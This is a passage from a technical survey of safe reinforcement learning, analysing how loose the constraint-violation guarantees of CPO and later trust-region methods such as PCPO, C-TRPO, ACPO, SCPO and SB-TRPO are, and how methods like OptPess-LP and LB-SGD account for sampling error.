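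Software can loosen the test further. The CPO code in the documentation for OmniSafe, a current library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, accepts a KL divergence of up to 1.5 times the target, which increases the slack in Proposition 2 by 22 percent. If the current policy is under the cost limit, the surrogate cost may rise by as much as the gap between the policy's cost and the limit. If it is over the limit, the code requires only that the surrogate cost not rise. A policy that averages 60 unsafe steps against a limit of 25 could therefore have a successor with a surrogate cost of 59, and Proposition 2 doesn't cover that successor.

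### Recovery steps

Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no step in the trust region appears to bring it back. In the simplified problem, a single step can lower the cost by at most √(2δs), where s = bᵀH⁻¹b. If c is larger than that, the problem has no solution, and CPO takes a recovery step instead:

x = −√(2δ/s) H⁻¹b.

This step moves to the edge of the trust region in the direction that lowers the estimated cost fastest, regardless of the reward. A line search follows, as before.

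Proposition 2 doesn't apply to the resulting policy. Its proof replaces the new policy's surrogate cost with d, which is valid only if that cost is at most d. After a recovery step, it is usually still higher. The inequality behind the proposition still holds, so the true cost is at most the surrogate cost plus the slack, but that total could be far above the limit. Achiam and colleagues don't bound the number of recovery steps a policy may need, and each policy along the way controls the robot for a full batch of episodes.

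Achiam and colleagues attribute the need for recovery to approximation errors, but it could arise even with exact calculations. An exact CPO update can leave the true cost above d by as much as the slack. If one step can't undo that excess, the next update has no solution. The penalized update doesn't have this problem. A safe first policy doesn't ensure that every later CPO update has a solution, so even with exact calculations, CPO lacks a bound that holds at every update.

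*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, which extends CPO to limits on the probability of a high cost, acknowledges the same gap in its guarantees. Its worst-case bound covers the ordinary update but not the recovery steps. The paper also notes that its bounds, like those for CPO, leave out the error from estimating advantages and expected costs.

### The size of the slack

Suppose, however, that every calculation is exact and every update has a solution. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01 in all their experiments, which makes the slack

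√(2 × 0.01) × 0.995 × ε_C / 0.005² ≈ 5,629 ε_C.

In one group of tasks, the robot earns reward for running in a wide circle but incurs a cost of 1 on every step outside a narrower safe zone. The highest possible discounted cost is 1/0.005 = 200, which a robot would reach by staying outside the zone forever. The cost limit for the four-legged and humanoid robots was 10. When ε_C is above about 0.034, the bound exceeds 200 and therefore rules out nothing.

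An ε_C of 0.034 is small. In the worst state, the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost by about one unsafe step in every 30 visits. A step size of 0.01 easily allows a change this large. The robots draw their actions from normal distributions, and a KL divergence of 0.01 is equivalent to shifting the mean of one action by 0.14 standard deviations. If a shift of one full standard deviation would add a quarter of an unsafe step to the future cost in some state, and smaller shifts have proportional effects, then this shift already makes ε_C about 0.035.

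The discount factor matters more than any other setting. The table uses a step size of 0.01 and a limit of 5 percent of the largest possible cost, as in the circle tasks for the larger robots.

| Discount factor γ | Largest possible discounted cost | Slack | ε_C above which the bound rules out nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 12.7 ε_C | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,400 ε_C | 0.068 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5,629 ε_C | 0.034 |
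| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 141,000 ε_C | 0.0067 |

At the 2017 settings, the trust region doesn't improve the bound. The simpler bound from Hölder's inequality, which needs no trust region, is 400ε_C, and the bound in Proposition 2 is 14 times as large. Proposition 2 gives the tighter bound only if δ is below about 0.00005, which is 1/200 of the value Achiam and colleagues used.

A useful guarantee would require a much smaller δ than the experiments used. If ε_C is 1, reducing the slack to a single unsafe step requires a δ of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Step length grows with √δ, so each update would be about 5,600 times shorter than in the experiments. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, because ε_C also shrinks as the policies get closer. If ε_C starts at 1 and shrinks in proportion to the step, a δ of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ is enough, and the steps are only 75 times shorter. Training that took 300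 updates might then take more than 20,000.

Short episodes make the comparison worse. In the Point-Gather task, a robot has 15 steps to collect apples while avoiding eight bombs, and each bomb it collects costs 1. The limit is an average cost of 0.1 per episode, or one bomb every ten episodes. No episode can cost more than 8, and the bound exceeds 8 once ε_C is above 0.0014, so it then rules nothing out.

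Achiam and colleagues used a safety margin, which they call cost shaping. In most of their tasks, they added a term to each step's cost, based on the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. A small neural network, updated throughout training, predicted this probability. The added term is never negative, so a policy that meets the limit on the shaped cost also meets the limit on the original cost. But the margin can't be larger than the limit itself, which was 10 for the larger robots in the circle tasks, and the slack is larger than 10 if ε_C is above 0.0018. Ray and colleagues left cost shaping out of their version of CPO.

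These thresholds would be less worrying if ε_C were known to be tiny, but Achiam and colleagues don't report it for any task. ε_C is a maximum over all states, and the humanoid's state consists of 102 continuous numbers, so an experimenter couldn't check every state but could compute the largest value in a batch. If the advantage estimates were accurate, that value would be a lower limit on ε_C. It could show that the bound is too large to be useful, but not that the bound is small enough to rely on.

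### Discounted theory and undiscounted limits

Even a tight version of Proposition 2 wouldn't cover the undiscounted limit that Ray and colleagues set, because discounted and undiscounted costs can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose one policy spends the first 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode in a hazard, and another spends the last 200 steps there. At γ = 0.995, their discounted costs are about 23.6 and 2.3. A discounted limit of 10 would reject the first policy, which meets Ray and colleagues' limit of 25, and accept the second, whose undiscounted cost is eight times that limit.

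Moving γ closer to 1 makes the two measures agree better, but it also increases the slack. Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, proved that the guarantees become uninformative in the limit. The long-run average reward per step equals the limit of (1 − γ) times the discounted return as γ approaches 1. Multiplying the guarantees for TRPO and CPO by 1 − γ removes only one of the two factors of 1/(1 − γ), so the guaranteed improvement goes to minus infinity. For costs, the slack per step likewise goes to plus infinity. At γ = 0.995, this slack is already 28ε_C, while the average cost per step can't exceed 1.

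Zhang and Ross derive a replacement bound that uses Kemeny's constant in place of 1/(1 − γ). This constant is the average number of steps the robot needs to reach a state drawn at random from its long-run distribution, so it is larger when the robot moves between regions more slowly. The new bound stays finite, but in its main form it assumes that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other under every policy. This assumption excludes irreversible failures, which are often the ones a designer most wants to prevent. The bound also uses the largest Kemeny constant of any policy, which Zhang and Ross consider impractical to calculate for large problems.

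The undiscounted bounds that Qi and colleagues derived for language models don't help here either. For a normal distribution, a KL divergence of 0.01 allows a total variation of about 0.056. If the new policy differs from the old one by that much in every state, the better of their two bounds permits an error of more than 200,000 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000 steps.

The assumption of finitely many states and actions is less of a problem. Achiam and colleagues adopt it "for simplicity", though their robots move in continuous spaces. The main steps of the proof should carry over if costs are bounded, with integrals replacing sums and a least upper bound replacing the maximum in ε_C. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, which presents a later trust-region method, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) similarly prove their results for finite spaces, then define the same quantities for continuous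 ones and give a formula for the KL divergence between normal distributions.

### What thirty episodes can show

Milosevic and colleagues write that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit of infinitely many samples, and that noisy estimates of cost advantages contribute to its overshooting in practice. The first claim is too strong, because Proposition 2 allows some constraint violation even with perfect data. Sampling adds further error, which the proposition does not account for.

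For the Point robot, each update in Ray and colleagues' experiments uses 30 episodes of 1,000 steps. How well can 30 episodes determine whether a policy meets a limit of 25? Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that requires no knowledge of the policy. It bounds the likely difference between a sample average and the true average when every sample lies in a known range. An episode can have anywhere from 0 to 1,000 unsafe steps, so the one-sided margin at 95 percent confidence is

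1,000 × √(ln 20 / (2 × 30)) ≈ 223 unsafe steps.

Even if the robot never entered a hazard in the whole batch, the inequality would only show that its expected cost is probably below 223. Certifying a limit of 25 would take about 2,400 episodes with no unsafe steps. Reducing the margin to 5 would take about 60,000 episodes per update, or 60 million steps, six times the length of the Point robot's entire training.

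Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every episode is either perfectly safe or unsafe throughout. Real episodes usually vary less. If their costs had a standard deviation of 40, the usual normal approximation would give a margin of about 12 instead of 223. That is still about half the limit, and the approximation fails when rare episodes account for much of the cost.

Suppose a policy has a 3 percent chance of getting stuck in a hazard for a whole episode and otherwise incurs no cost. Its expected cost is 30, which violates the limit. But 40 percent of batches would contain no such episode, and from those batches CPO would estimate the policy's cost at zero. An event with a probability of 0.001 per episode would be absent from 97 percent of batches, but the robot would still experience it about ten times over the 10,000 episodes of a full training run.

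The 2017 experiments used more data for some tasks. A batch for Point-Gather contained about 3,300 episodes of 15 steps each. Because an episode's cost can be as high as 8, the Hoeffding margin is still 0.17, which is larger than the limit of 0.1.

All these margins apply to the current policy, which the program fixed before collecting the batch. The estimate for the next policy is harder because the program chooses that policy using the same data and has to reweight actions that the old policy took. Errors in the value network add to the difficulty. Milosevic and colleagues tested their method by adding random noise to its cost value estimates while training a simulated four-legged robot. The more noise they added, the more the successive policies exceeded the limit in total.

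### Justifying the form of the update

One could reply that Proposition 2 was meant to guide algorithm design, not to predict the size of a violation. A worst-case bound can show which quantities an algorithm should control, even if its constants are far too large. Achiam and colleagues partly take this view, writing that the bound "justifies" using the surrogate. On this reading, the theory supports keeping the surrogate cost under the limit and the average KL divergence small.

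Ilyas and colleagues compared TRPO's surrogate with the true reward as they moved the policy along its update direction. Early in training, the two agreed fairly well. Later, with batches of the usual size, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more data, TRPO's surrogate followed the true reward much more closely, while PPO's update still pointed toward lower reward. This suggests that, at least for rewards, TRPO's surrogate is reasonable and much of the mismatch comes from sampling noise.

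*Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) finds no strong correspondence between enforcing a trust region and improving the policy. PPO can far exceed the limit it is supposed to enforce on changes in action probabilities, while a plain policy gradient method stays within that limit without enforcing it. The paper argues that trust-region methods may owe part of their success to hyperparameter tuning and other practical choices.

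The reply is more convincing for rewards than for costs. If updates usually improve the reward, an occasional bad step wastes some training time, and the next batch may repair it. If a step raises the cost too far, the unsafe policy runs for about 30 episodes before the next update can correct it. Unless ε_C is very small, Proposition 2 at the 2017 settings doesn't give a designer a usable advance estimate of how unsafe those episodes could be.

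## Later trust-region updates with different guarantees

CPO's bound on constraint violation is usually too loose to be informative at the settings Achiam and colleagues used, and CPO has no bound when a single update can't bring a policy back under its cost limit. Later methods keep the trust region but change how they enforce the limit, which cost they limit, or how much a single update must achieve. Most of their theorems reuse the CPO proof and inherit much of its looseness.

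### Projecting back onto the limit

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which handles reward and cost one after the other. PCPO first takes an ordinary TRPO step, which raises the reward and ignores the cost. If the resulting policy breaks the limit, PCPO projects it back to the nearest policy whose surrogate cost is at most d.

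For a neural network, PCPO uses the same linear and quadratic approximations as CPO. If x_R is the TRPO step, b the cost gradient and c the current policy's excess over the limit, the full step is

x = x_R − max(0, (c + bᵀx_R) / (bᵀL⁻¹b)) L⁻¹b.

The matrix L determines what "nearest" means. If L is H, the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, distance reflects how much the policy's behavior changes, while the identity matrix gives the ordinary distance between parameters.

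If the current policy meets the cost limit and PCPO projects by KL divergence, the new policy's expected cost has the same bound as in CPO's Proposition 2. The proof uses the fact that projecting onto a convex set never moves a policy farther from one already in the set. The current policy is in the set, so the projected policy is no farther from it than the policy from the TRPO step was, and the average KL divergence stays within δ.

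That argument requires the set of policies that meet the surrogate limit to be closed and convex. The set would be convex if a policy could have any action probabilities, because the surrogate cost is linear in those probabilities, but the policies that a particular neural network can produce generally don't form a convex set. The proof also treats the KL divergence as symmetric, which is only approximately true for small steps. Yang and colleagues prove no such bound for projection by parameter distance.

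PCPO's main theoretical addition is a bound for a policy that starts over the limit. In this case, the theorem replaces δ in the slack with

δ + c²/(2s), where s = bᵀH⁻¹b.

The extra term is approximately the KL divergence of the shortest step that removes the excess. CPO needs a recovery step exactly when this term is larger than δ, so in those cases PCPO's slack is more than √2 times the usual amount. If a policy is over its limit by three times as much as one trust-region step can undo, the extra term is 9δ and the slack grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, not counting any increase in ε_C from the longer step. CPO would need at least three updates to get back under the limit. PCPO is designed to do so in one, but its estimates are less reliable over the longer step.

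PCPO also omits the line search, so it doesn't correct errors in the linear cost formula. In the two-state example with a limit of 0.028, PCPO would accept the update from 0.1 to 0.2, which CPO's line search rejects. Yang and colleagues argue that the linear formula is accurate enough when δ is small, and they used a δ of 0.0001, a hundredth of the value in the 2017 experiments. At γ = 0.995, the smaller δ reduces the slack from 5,629ε_C to 563ε_C, which is still more than the 400ε_C that Hölder's inequality gives without a trust region.

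Two related methods, FOCOPS and CUP, avoid second derivatives. FOCOPS solves nearly the same problem as CPO over all possible policies, then fits the network to the solution. CUP projects each update onto a feasible set built from more general surrogate bounds.

### A barrier inside the trust region

CPO's cost limit has no effect on an update until the policy gets close to it. Milosevic and colleagues designed C-TRPO to make the limit affect updates earlier. It changes the measure of distance between policies so that a policy at the cost limit is infinitely far from any safe policy. A trust region of any finite size around a safe policy then contains only safe policies.

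They build this distance from a mirror function, a convex function that determines a divergence. To compare two policies, take the tangent to the function at one of them and measure the gap between the function and the tangent at the other. This gap is called a Bregman divergence. TRPO's average KL divergence is a Bregman divergence for a mirror function Φ_K based on the entropy of the policy's actions. C-TRPO adds a term for the cost:

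Φ_C(π) = Φ_K(π) + βφ(d − J_C(π)).

The function φ is convex and becomes infinitely steep as its argument approaches zero. Milosevic and colleagues suggest −log x or x log x. The weight β sets how strongly the barrier acts. Formally, they define these functions on the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. Expected cost is linear in these shares, which keeps the mirror function convex.

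With φ(x) = −log x, suppose the margin below the limit is m before the update and m′ after it. The barrier adds

β[m/m′ − 1 − log(m/m′)]

to the divergence. This grows without bound as m′ approaches zero. For β = 1 and δ = 0.01, an exact update can use up at most about 13 percent of the remaining margin. A policy that is 5 below its limit would still be at least 4.35 below it after the update. The next update could use up at most 13 percent of what is left, so the policy could approach the limit but never cross it.

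If the first policy is safe and the algorithm solves every update exactly, C-TRPO therefore never violates the limit. This guarantee is stronger than Proposition 2 because it has no slack and doesn't depend on ε_C. In the two-state example with a limit of 0.03, the exact trust region excludes the update from 0.1 to 0.2 at any step size, because the new policy's true cost is 0.0396.

But computing that divergence requires the new policy's true expected cost, which the algorithm doesn't have. Milosevic and colleagues replace it with the surrogate cost, so the barrier keeps the surrogate, rather than the true cost, under the limit. In the example, the surrogate is 0.0297, which a barrier around 0.03 doesn't rule out.

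The computable version also compares the two policies in the opposite order, which matters for x log x, the function Milosevic and colleagues used in their experiments. The exact barrier for x log x is infinite at the limit. With the order reversed, the barrier at the limit is only β times the old policy's margin, so it does little to restrain a policy that is already close to the limit. Milosevic and colleagues scale expected costs by 1 − γ. On that scale, with β = 1, the update from 0.1 to 0.2 has a divergence of about 0.0007, of which the barrier contributes 0.0002 and the KL divergence 0.0005. A step size of 0.001 would allow the update, and the robot would break its limit.

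C-TRPO still has a CPO-type bound. The new policy's expected cost is at most its surrogate cost plus the usual slack, with δ reduced by the share of the divergence that the barrier takes up. In this example, at a step size of 0.001, this reduction makes the slack about 10 percent smaller. A larger β makes the updates more cautious, and as β approaches zero, C-TRPO becomes CPO.

Milosevic and colleagues also prove that policies stay safe if they change continuously, following the natural policy gradient under the new geometry. That theorem requires a parameterization that can represent every policy, such as a table with an entry for each state and action. They infer that C-TRPO will stay safe if the trust region is small and the advantage estimates are accurate enough, but they don't say how small or how accurate.

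When errors push a policy over the cost limit, C-TRPO switches to recovery steps that aim only to lower the cost. It resumes optimizing reward once the cost falls to a set fraction of the limit, which was 80 percent in the paper's experiments. This leaves the next ordinary update some room below the limit, but the zero-violation argument doesn't cover the recovery steps.

### Limiting the long-run average

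Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024), in *ACPO*, limit the average cost per step over an endless run, which gives late costs the same weight as early ones. Their update looks like CPO's, but an action's cost advantage now means the total extra cost it causes before the robot settles back into its usual pattern. Their theorem says that the new policy's average cost is at most

d + √(2(δ + V)) κ ε̄_C.

Here ε̄_C is the worst-case cost advantage for average costs, and V is the square of the amount by which the old policy exceeded the limit, or zero if it met the limit. The constant κ replaces one of CPO's factors of 1/(1 − γ) and depends on how quickly the robot's starting state stops affecting its later states. It is the largest value of 1/√(1 − λ) over the eigenvalues λ of the new policy's transition matrix, excluding the eigenvalue of 1 that every such matrix has. When the robot moves slowly between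 regions, one of these eigenvalues is close to 1 and κ is large.

The theorem depends on a lemma that bounds how much the long-run state distribution shifts when the policy changes. The shift, measured in total variation, is supposed to be at most the average change in the policy times the largest κ of any policy. Agnihotri and colleagues describe this bound as tighter than the earlier one by Zhang and Ross, which uses Kemeny's constant.

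As stated, however, the lemma is false, as an example with two states shows. In state 1, action A moves the robot to state 2 with probability 0.01, and action B always moves it there. From state 2, the robot returns to state 1 with probability 0.01, whichever action it takes. If the old policy always chooses B, the robot spends about 1 percent of its time in state 1. If the new policy always chooses A, it spends 50 percent of its time there, a shift of 0.49. The policies differ completely in state 1 and not at all in state 2, so the average change over the old policy's states is 0.0099. The largest κ is 1/√0.02, or about 7.1, so the lemma's bound on the shift is 0.07, a seventh of the actual shift.

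Kemeny's constant is 51 in this example, which is large enough to cover the shift. A guarantee for long-run average cost is therefore possible, but it needs a larger constant than the one in the ACPO theorem.

A separate problem is that Agnihotri and colleagues obtain the term V from PCPO's projection argument, but ACPO doesn't project. If the ACPO update has a solution, the trust region already limits the KL divergence to δ, so V is unnecessary. If it has no solution, ACPO takes a recovery step that the proof doesn't cover. This step combines a move that lowers cost with a move that lowers reward, because they reason that less reward also means fewer violations in their tasks.

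Even a correct bound on long-run average cost would not limit the cost early in a run. A robot could spend its first 1,000 steps in an area full of hazards, almost never return, and still have a long-run average cost near zero. The theorem also does not cover irreversible failures, for the same reason as the bound by Zhang and Ross.

### Limiting the chance of a costly episode

A policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost and still produce a few episodes with very high cost. Canary, the method in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limits the probability that an episode's total discounted cost C exceeds d. The requirement is P(C > d) ≤ η, where η is the largest probability the designer allows.

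The obvious approach is to give each episode a cost of 1 if it goes over d and 0 otherwise, then run CPO on that cost. When η is small, though, few episodes go over, so the algorithm gets little information about which actions to avoid. Canary uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits the chance of a high value using only the mean and the variance. If the mean is J_C and the variance is σ², the requirement holds whenever

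J_C ≤ d and (1/η − 1)σ² ≤ (d − J_C)².

For a limit of 25 and η = 0.05, the mean has to be at least 4.36 standard deviations below 25. If the standard deviation is 4, the mean can be at most about 7.6. A normal distribution with the same standard deviation could have a mean of 18.4 and still exceed 25 only 5% of the time. The rule requires a lower mean because it has to hold for every distribution with that mean and variance.

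To use trust-region theory, Canary has to write the variance as a sum of per-step costs, which it does by including the cost accumulated so far in the robot's state. If the running total is y and the next step has cost c, the square of the total rises by 2yc + c². These increases add up to the square of the episode's total cost, so an algorithm can estimate the average of this square like any other expected cost. With discounting, the state also has to include the current discount, γ^t.

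The theorem then applies the CPO bound to both the mean and the square. The mean can exceed d by the same slack as in Proposition 2, and the variance condition has its own slack with the same factor of √(2δ)γ/(1 − γ)².

Neither bound limits the probability that an episode exceeds d. Cantelli's inequality gives no useful limit on that probability once the mean reaches d, and the theorem allows the mean to go above d. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* acknowledges that none of its updates guarantees the limit on probability. Even when a policy meets the requirement at η = 0.05, one episode in 20 may exceed d by any amount.

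### Limiting the worst step of an episode

Total cost is the wrong quantity to limit when a constraint must hold at every moment. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the example of a robot that should release a glass only over a stable surface. Their method, SCPO, limits the expected value of the highest single-step cost in an episode.

To express the maximum cost as a sum, SCPO includes the highest cost so far in the robot's state and counts only the increases in it. If the costs of an episode's steps are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the increases are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the maximum, 0.5. The usual theory of advantages then applies to the increases, without discounting and over a fixed number of steps T.

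When each step's cost is either 0 or 1, the expected maximum is the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step. This reverses the comparison between two policies that both meet a limit of 25 on total cost. A robot that spends 25 steps of every episode in hazards has an expected maximum of 1, while one that avoids hazards in 39 of every 40 episodes but spends the entire remaining episode in a hazard has an expected maximum of 0.025.

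SCPO also keeps the error term in its constraint, as the penalized update that Achiam and colleagues derived before CPO did. If J_D is the expected maximum cost and A_D the corresponding advantage, a new policy must satisfy

J_D(π_k) + total expected A_D + 2Tε_D√(δ/2) ≤ d,

where the total runs over the states of an episode under the old policy and ε_D is the worst-case advantage for the maximum cost. If the left side really is an upper bound on the new policy's expected maximum, every solution meets the limit with no slack. A safe current policy always satisfies the condition too, because ε_D is zero if the policy doesn't change.

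However, the proof supports only a larger error term than the one printed. It uses Jensen's inequality to replace total variation with KL divergence, which requires state weights that add up to 1. SCPO's state weights add up to T, the number of steps in the episode. The error term should therefore be T times as large if δ limits the average KL divergence per step, or √T times as large if δ limits the sum over the episode. For an episode of 1,000 steps, these factors are 1,000 and about 32.

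Even without the missing factor, the error term is large. For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, it is about 141ε_D. If each step's cost is 0 or 1, the expected maximum can't exceed 1, but the error term alone exceeds 1 when ε_D is above about 0.007. A new policy could then meet the condition only if the surrogate for its expected maximum were negative, even though the true expected maximum can't be.

Zhao and colleagues set the limit to zero in their experiments. An untrained robot almost certainly exceeds that limit, and the program makes the limit harder to meet by adding an estimate of the error term to the excess. When the simplified problem has no solution, the program takes a recovery step. If neither that step nor any shorter one passes the usual test, the program accepts a step that doesn't raise the estimated cost. The proposition doesn't cover policies the program accepts this way.

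The network is also hard to train to estimate how much further the maximum will rise, because the correct value is zero for every state after the worst step. Zhao and colleagues discard many of these zeros so that the network doesn't end up predicting zero everywhere. This helps training but probably biases the estimates upward.

Of the methods here, SCPO comes closest to a per-step guarantee. With a limit of zero, an exact version that started from a safe policy would never produce a policy with any chance of an unsafe step. With a limit of 0.05, one episode in 20 could contain a collision, and SCPO provides no way to identify or stop it. Zhao and colleagues think safety can't be guaranteed at every step of training without prior knowledge of how the environment behaves. They also acknowledge that violations could still happen after training, because their theory covers only averages.

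Two follow-up methods address different parts of this gap. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) limits a high-probability upper bound on the maximum cost rather than the average cost. *Learn With Imagination* (2023) uses a filter during training to replace unsafe actions with safe ones, while the policy learns to avoid the violations it would have committed without the filter. The policy is evaluated without the filter, so its safety then depends on what it has learned.

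### Asking for a share of the possible reduction

When the cost limit is zero, every CPO update is a recovery step that ignores the reward until CPO finds a policy with no cost. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, show that this can trap the robot in a poor policy even if every calculation is exact.

In their example, the robot earns its reward by going from one state to a second, where one action is dangerous and the other is safe. The best policy always goes to the second state and takes the safe action there. At first, however, the robot sometimes takes the dangerous action, so the fastest way to lower the cost includes going to the second state less often. CPO never raises the probability of going there above its initial value, so a robot that starts out going there 10 percent of the time can earn at most 10 percent of the available reward.

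SB-TRPO requires each new policy to achieve only a fixed fraction f, or more, of the largest reduction in expected cost possible within the trust region. Among the policies that do, it chooses the one with the highest reward. If the current cost is 60, the lowest reachable cost is 40 and f is 0.5, the new policy's cost must be at most 50. Such a policy always exists, so SB-TRPO doesn't need separate recovery steps. With f = 1, it is the same as CPO with a cost limit of zero, except that where CPO would take a recovery step, SB-TRPO breaks ties in favor of reward.

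Wagner and colleagues prove that for any f above zero, the exact update's expected cost converges to the lowest possible value. If f is also below 1, the reward converges to the highest value achievable at that cost. The theorem requires finitely many states and actions and uses true expected costs rather than surrogates. Under these conditions, no update raises the cost.

SB-TRPO's theorem guarantees the direction in which cost changes, but not the level it reaches. Cost may fall from 60 to 50 and then to 45, and the theorem doesn't limit how many updates it takes to reach any particular cost. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in simulation or another controlled setting, and they treat safety during training as out of scope. For a factory arm that learns while it works, the theorem gives a weaker guarantee than an exact C-TRPO update would.

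The program mixes two steps of equal KL size, one that raises the reward as fast as possible and one that lowers the cost as fast as possible. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 3, the cost step would lower it by 5, and f is 0.6. The required cost reduction is then 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the program gives the cost step a weight of 0.75 and the reward step a weight of 0.25, which changes the cost by 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 5 = −3. Any such mixture stays within the quadratic approximation of the trust region.

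For this version, the theorem guarantees only that a sufficiently small move in the mixed direction lowers the cost if the cost gradient isn't zero. Such a move also doesn't lower the reward if f is less than 1, the reward gradient isn't zero and the cost step isn't in a direction that lowers the reward. The theorem assumes exact gradients and doesn't specify how small the move has to be.

Most untrained policies violate their constraints, so a theorem that requires a safe starting policy does not cover the beginning of training. FCPO, a method presented at AAMAS 2026, also addresses infeasible starting policies.

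### How far each theorem reaches

All of these theorems leave out the sampling error in the programs that researchers actually ran, and most have other gaps as well.

| Method | Quantity in the theorem | Main premises | Does the theorem cover the algorithm as run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | Expected discounted cost, up to d plus slack | KL projection onto a convex set; nearly symmetric KL divergence | No. The program uses a linear cost formula with no line search |
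| C-TRPO, exact update | Expected discounted cost, below d with no slack | Safe first policy; known true cost of every candidate policy | No. The program can't compute this update |
| C-TRPO, computable update | Expected discounted cost, up to d plus slack | Exact advantages and surrogate cost | Only in part. Recovery steps fall outside it |
| ACPO | Long-run average cost per step, up to d plus slack | Every state reachable from every other; a lemma that fails as stated | No. The proof also describes a projection that ACPO doesn't perform |
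| Canary | Mean and variance condition, each with slack | Bounded costs; exact advantages; an update that has a solution | Only in part. It doesn't bound the probability itself |
| SCPO | Expected maximum cost in an episode, at most d with no slack | An update that has a solution; an error term that is too small as printed | No. The program also accepts policies that fail the condition |
| SB-TRPO, exact update | Expected cost, which never rises and converges to its minimum | Finitely many states and actions; known true costs | No. The program has only a guarantee for sufficiently small steps |

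## Guarantees that account for sampling error

The guarantees for CPO and its successors do not account for sampling error. A guarantee for policies learned from finite data needs a confidence level, such as a 95 percent chance that no policy breaks the limit during training.

Demanding more confidence widens the error margin only moderately. For a single policy of the Point robot, Hoeffding's inequality gave a margin of 223 unsafe steps from 30 episodes, with 95 percent confidence. Requiring the estimates for all 333 policies to hold at once, with the same confidence, raises the margin to about 383. Reducing the margin is harder, because halving it takes four times as many episodes.

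To be safe despite sampling error, an algorithm has to keep the estimated cost plus the error margin under the limit. This excludes many safe policies, and before the first episode it excludes all of them. The designer therefore has to supply a starting policy that is known to be safe. That policy's cost also has to be far enough below the limit to leave room for the margin, or no change to it could be shown to be safe.

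### Policies that are safe under every plausible model

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses these principles in an algorithm called OptPess-LP. The algorithm applies to problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. Costs are undiscounted, as in the limit that Ray and colleagues set.

The algorithm counts how often the robot has taken each action in each state at each step of an episode. From these records it estimates the action's cost and the probabilities of the next states. After N visits, each estimate has a confidence radius of

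w = √(Z/N), where Z = log(16S²AHK/ω).

K is the number of episodes in the run and ω is the allowed probability of failure. With probability at least 1 − ω, every estimate in every episode is within its radius of the true value.

OptPess-LP then adds (1 + HS)w to the estimated cost of each action to account for uncertainty. The 1 covers error in the cost estimate, and the HS covers error in the dynamics, because each of the S next-state probabilities may be off by w and ending up in the wrong state can add at most H to the total cost. This pessimistic cost is an upper bound on the true cost of every policy at once, so any policy whose pessimistic cost is at most d is safe under all the dynamics that fit the data.

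The algorithm uses linear programming to pick the policy in this set with the highest estimated reward. The reward estimate includes a bonus for actions the robot has rarely tried. Without this bonus, the pessimistic cost estimates could keep the robot from ever collecting the data that would shrink the radii.

Early in training the set is empty because the radii are so large that even the known safe policy's pessimistic cost is too high. OptPess-LP runs this policy, whose true cost is c₀, until its pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. By then the set also contains policies close to it, and learning can begin.

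With probability at least 1 − ω, every policy in the run meets the limit, with no slack. Over K episodes, the total reward lost compared with the best safe policy grows roughly as √K, so the average loss per episode shrinks toward zero.

The wait before learning begins can be very long. In the two-state example with a limit of 0.03, if the known safe policy sets both probabilities to 0.1, its undiscounted cost is 0.01, so its pessimistic cost has to fall below 0.02. In a run of a billion episodes at 95 percent confidence, the robot would repeat the safe policy for about 100 million episodes before trying anything else. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15,000 episodes are enough to estimate that one policy's cost to within 0.01. The wait is so much longer because the bound covers every possible policy and its constants are loose.

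Liu, Zhou and colleagues also give an algorithm for designers who don't know a safe policy but do know that some policy achieves a particular cost below the limit. The algorithm breaks the limit early in training, but the total violation stays below a constant however long the run lasts. That total is a signed sum, so episodes under the limit cancel episodes over it. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee without this cancellation. During an initial estimation phase, each policy may exceed the limit by a bounded amount. After that, with high probability, every policy the robot runs and the policy the algorithm returns are all safe.

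### A barrier with a limited step

A robot that moves through continuous space almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so counting visits doesn't work. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, adjust the policy's parameters directly, as CPO does. Their method, LB-SGD, comes from earlier work on constrained optimization and uses gradient steps to maximize

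J(π) + η log(d − J_C(π)).

C-TRPO has a similar barrier in its measure of distance between policies, but here the barrier is part of the objective. The gradient of the second term is η times the gradient of the margin d − J_C, divided by the margin. This gradient grows as the policy approaches the limit and pushes the policy back.

The barrier alone can't prevent a violation, because a long step could jump right over the limit. LB-SGD therefore restricts the length of each step to at most

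m / (√(Mm) + 2b).

Here m is a lower confidence bound on the margin, b is an upper confidence bound on how fast the margin changes in the direction of the step, and M limits the curvature. If m = 4 and M = b = 1, the step length can be at most 1. The margin then shrinks by at most 1 from the slope and 0.5 from the curvature, which leaves at least 2.5. A step always reduces the margin by at most half of m.

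Repeated halving could still bring the margin so close to zero that no realistic batch could measure it. To rule this out, Ni and Kamgarpour assume that whenever a policy is near the limit, some change to its parameters would move it away at a guaranteed minimum rate. The margin then never falls below a fixed multiple of η. They show that without this assumption, the margin can become exponentially small as η shrinks.

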